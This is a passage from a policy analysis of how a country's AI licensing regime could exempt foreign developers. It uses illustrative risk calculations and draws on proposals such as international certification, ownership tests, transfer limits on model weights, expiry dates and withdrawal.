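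The model also implies that exemptions can encourage companies to lobby for weak rules. Before the exemption, Tarn gains from weak rules in A only when it operates in A. Once C exempts A's developers, weak rules in A also give Tarn easier access to C, so it has more reason to lobby A's regulator. Lancieri and colleagues claim that technology companies have already captured Ireland's privacy regulator, which supervises many of them for the whole EU.

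This model is simplified and doesn't estimate how likely any outcome is. The GovAI figures fit it only partly. Companies withheld AI models from Europe, as expected under it, but did so less often over time. GovAI suggests that clearer rules and companies' growing commercial interest in selling everywhere may explain the fall. Both would also make compliance more attractive in the model.

### When one careless developer is enough

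Adding up risk across 100 units suits harms such as fraud, where more careless training means more victims. A catastrophe that affects everyone needs to happen only once. Suppose that three developers work at the frontier, and that each might cause such a catastrophe in a given period. Two hold licences and have a 1% chance each. The third is exempt and has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

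1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 11.8%

If stricter licence terms then halve the risk from the two licensed developers, the chance barely changes:

1 − 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.90 = 10.9%

C would achieve far more by persuading the exempt developer to be more careful:

| Change | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| The licensed developers halve their risk | 10.9% |
| The licensed developers remove their risk completely | 10.0% |
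| The exempt developer halves its risk | 6.9% |
| The exempt developer becomes as safe as the licensed ones | 3.0% |
| One licensed developer moves and becomes as risky as the exempt one | 19.8% |

These percentages are also illustrative, and the calculation assumes the three developers fail independently. If the same mistake could affect all three, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be lower than 11.8%, though never below the exempt developer's 10%.

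The result depends most on the assumption that the exempt developer is ten times as risky as each of the others. Simply adding the three risks gives 12%, almost the same answer, so the choice of formula makes little difference. If the exempt developer were as safe as the licensed ones, the exemption would do no special damage. The total risk would be 3.0%, and halving the risk from the two licensed developers would cut it to 2.0%.

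Nobody has measured how much riskier one frontier developer is than another. A government would presumably exempt countries whose developers it thinks are careful, so a tenfold difference may be unlikely for a well-chosen ally. But the calculation shows why looking at the average risk of a country's developers isn't enough. If C exempted a country with four careful developers and one reckless one, the reckless one would account for most of the danger.

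### Would foreign competition make a licence pointless?

Opponents of licensing can use the same numbers. If the careless developer is in a country that C can't influence, the licence reduces the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point, while slowing down the two safest developers. A supporter can answer that one percentage point is a lot when the harm is a catastrophe. It also matters what the two developers would do without a licence. If they cut corners to keep up and their risk rose to 5% each, the total would be:

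1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 18.8%

The foreign developer's recklessness alone is therefore not a reason for C's developers to be reckless too. The argument against licensing also depends on the claim that staying ahead adds more to the country's safety than the extra risk takes away. Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three assumptions behind it.

One argument is that deregulation produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The comparison dates from early 2025 and depends on the measure of performance, but it suggests that a few months' advantage may not last. The narrowing gap also weakens the case for a purely domestic licence, because if abilities spread within months, unlicensed developers abroad will soon have whatever the licensed ones have.

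Another assumption is that safety rules slow companies down a lot. Abiri argues that clear rules can attract investment and improve products, and compares AI with cars, where environmental standards encouraged electric vehicles. He acknowledges in a footnote that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Car makers had years to adapt, whereas a three-month wait for a licence could use up a large part of a frontier model's useful life.

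The third assumption is that a faster, less regulated industry improves national security overall. Abiri answers that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and in the long term encourages companies to deploy systems they can't control. This is his strongest reply, because accidents by a country's own developers and thefts of their models harm that country whether or not it is winning the AI race.

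The disagreement depends mostly on whether foreign developers will continue regardless of C's rules. They probably will if C regulates only its own companies. They have more reason to change if they need C's customers or chips, which is why the designs meant to protect a regime from exemptions rely on trade pressure.

### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose that governments agree on minimum standards and set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to audit each country's rules and regulator. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could still build military systems outside it.

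The plan borrows from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits countries' safety oversight. ICAO can't ground aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country falls short of ICAO standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) makes the same comparison when it suggests import restrictions on AI from uncertified countries.

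This design addresses the risk that a lax country will attract developers or shelter a careless one. An uncertified country would lose customers and perhaps chips, so its government would have a reason to tighten its rules. The plan could make enforcing the bans a condition of certification. Governments are usually tempted to leave sanctions to others, but a government that did so here would lose its own access to the other certified countries' markets. Trager and colleagues also cite a study which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

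In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could start the regime and let its trade rules draw in others. This makes the regime easier to start, but the first members would write standards that later members had to accept.

Certification requires more of the favoured country than a simple place on a list does. The country must fund a competent regulator, open its system to audit and give up some trade with uncertified countries. The lost trade could be very large if one of those countries were China or the United States. Smaller countries could reduce the expense by having the international body monitor companies for them. Countries with frontier developers might fear that foreign auditors would steal secrets, so the plan leaves inspection of companies to national regulators.

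The plan's hardest practical problem is detecting whether ordinary goods were made using uncertified AI. A customs officer can see which airline owns a plane but can't tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. Trager and colleagues point out that monitoring is difficult when certified and uncertified products look alike, and mention techniques for marking digital files. These techniques wouldn't help much when an engineer copies a model's answer into a new design. A narrower ban on the models themselves would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on uncertified countries.

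Certification also applies to whole countries, so it could miss a reckless developer in a generally careful country. Similarly, Malta's regulator was well resourced but licensed one crypto firm too early.

The plan needs broad agreement on minimum standards, which may be easier to reach on some subjects than others. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds strong benefits from international rules on model testing, incident monitoring, risk management and the oversight of computing providers, partly because companies could otherwise move to avoid national rules. It finds lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and chip distribution. Governments would have less to agree on if the certificate covered only the first group.

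### Testing whether another country's rules are comparable

C could judge foreign rules itself, without waiting for an international body. This addresses the main danger of an unconditional list, which is that it could exempt a friendly country with no real AI rules. In the leakage example, C would distinguish an A that cuts risk to 0.5 from one that leaves it at 1.

Aviation again offers a model. Trager and colleagues note that China's civil aviation law accepts foreign crew licences if the rules for issuing them at least meet ICAO's minimum standards. An official can apply that test because ICAO's minimum is written down, whereas C would have only its own AI law to compare foreign rules with.

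Comparing statutes is not enough, since A might pass a strict law and never enforce it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on their rules for AI agents, and a country can get a middle grade for having specific policies, but the top two grades also require regulatory action. The hallmarks of cooperation it grades include whether countries have signed agreements on AI regulation and whether their market-access rules cover AI services from abroad. C could use these cooperation indicators to check whether A would help with an investigation, but a country can sign many agreements and still supervise its developers badly.

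Some of the relevant rules may also be secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security measures because researchers can't distinguish an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. C's officials would have the same difficulty unless A showed them its rules in confidence. For example, another government could not use public records to assess the secret American framework for reviewing frontier models.

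An exemption limits the favoured country's freedom to regulate differently. Whenever the licensing country tightened its requirements, the favoured country would have to do the same or risk losing the exemption, even if its voters preferred another approach. This is hardest on a small country with one or two developers, which would need a full regulator to keep an exemption that few of its companies use.

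*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a way to avoid comparing whole countries. Governments would set their own goals and approve private regulators that met them. A developer could gain access to several countries by choosing a regulator that all of them had approved. A and C would not need to agree on detailed standards, but developers would be choosing their own regulators, much as shipowners choose their flags. C would therefore have to check the private regulators' work and withdraw approval from lenient ones.

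### Tracing owners and controlling what happens next

An exemption can also fail because the wrong company obtains it. A developer from a rival country could set up a subsidiary in A, as buyers for China and Iran did in Canada when American arms exports there needed no licence. Basing the exemption on where a developer's ultimate parent is headquartered prevents this, but A loses some foreign investment. If Tarn needed money to train its next model and the best offer came from a rival country, it would have to choose between accepting the offer and keeping its exemption.

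The test does not stop C's own developers from leaving. A company from C could create a new parent company in A and keep its engineers at home, as the companies in the European Investment Bank's study did with American parents. Its ultimate parent would then be in the exempt country on paper. C could prevent this by also asking where the company does most of its research and where its senior managers work.

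C wants to know who controls the developer and how it behaves, and the parent company's address is only a proxy for this. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how such proxies can fail. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union then planned a weapon that would enter an orbital path but strike its target before completing a full circle, so the ban did not cover it. Companies with good lawyers will probably look for similar gaps in a rule about parent companies.

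Limits on onward transfer address the risk that trustworthy firms in A later pass the technology to someone untrustworthy. C could let A's companies receive model weights without a licence, provided they got C's permission before sending the weights to another country or selling the business that holds them. The United States attaches a similar condition to its arms exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom.

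The condition reduces trade between A's companies and third countries. A cloud provider in A might have to refuse a customer in a friendly country or wait for C's approval, while a competitor in C could deal directly with its own government. For model weights, C would also need to require secure storage and records of who had access, because requiring approval for transfers doesn't prevent theft.

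Publishing a model's weights transfers them to everyone, so C would have to forbid A's firms from publishing weights they received under the exemption, or accept that the limit on onward transfer had no effect. Banning A's developers from publishing models they trained themselves would be a much greater demand, and A might reasonably refuse it if open models were an important part of its industry.

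### Expiry dates and withdrawal

A country that deserves an exemption when it is granted may no longer deserve it five years later. Its government may change, its regulator may lose staff, or its developers may build far more dangerous models than anyone first considered. An expiry date makes the licensing country review the exemption. If officials do nothing, the exemption ends, whereas an exemption without an expiry date continues until somebody is willing to offend an ally by revoking it.

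The right interval between reviews is a compromise. Frontier developers replace their models within months, which favours frequent review, but companies plan data centres years ahead. If the exemption could end next year, a developer in A might apply for C's full licence anyway, and A would get little from its favoured status. A's government would also have to negotiate repeatedly, and C could use the talks to demand concessions unrelated to safety. One solution is a longer exemption that applies only up to a stated level of computation or capability, so that a much more powerful model needs a new decision. Expiry dates can also slip, as when the US Treasury gave its first favoured investor countries an extra year to meet its conditions.

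A government can withdraw an exemption when a problem can't wait for the expiry date, such as a serious accident or a refusal to share information. But a government that delays action against a single firm for diplomatic reasons, as the United States apparently did with Megaspeed, may delay even longer before withdrawing a whole country's exemption.

C would find it easier to suspend part of A's exemption than to end all of it. Trager and colleagues recount that when a Russian airliner crashed in 2015 after leaving the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh, Britain stopped flights to and from that airport but did not ban all flights to Egypt. C could similarly suspend the exemption for one developer or one kind of model and leave the rest in place. The law could also make suspension automatic in defined cases, such as when A's regulator had not handed over test results within 30 days. C's ministers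 would then have to act publicly to keep the exemption.

If C suddenly withdraws the exemption, A's careful developers lose customers along with the developer that caused the problem. Businesses in C that depend on A's models suffer too. A notice period would reduce this harm but leave C exposed to the danger for longer. Withdrawal also can't recall weights that a developer published while exempt.
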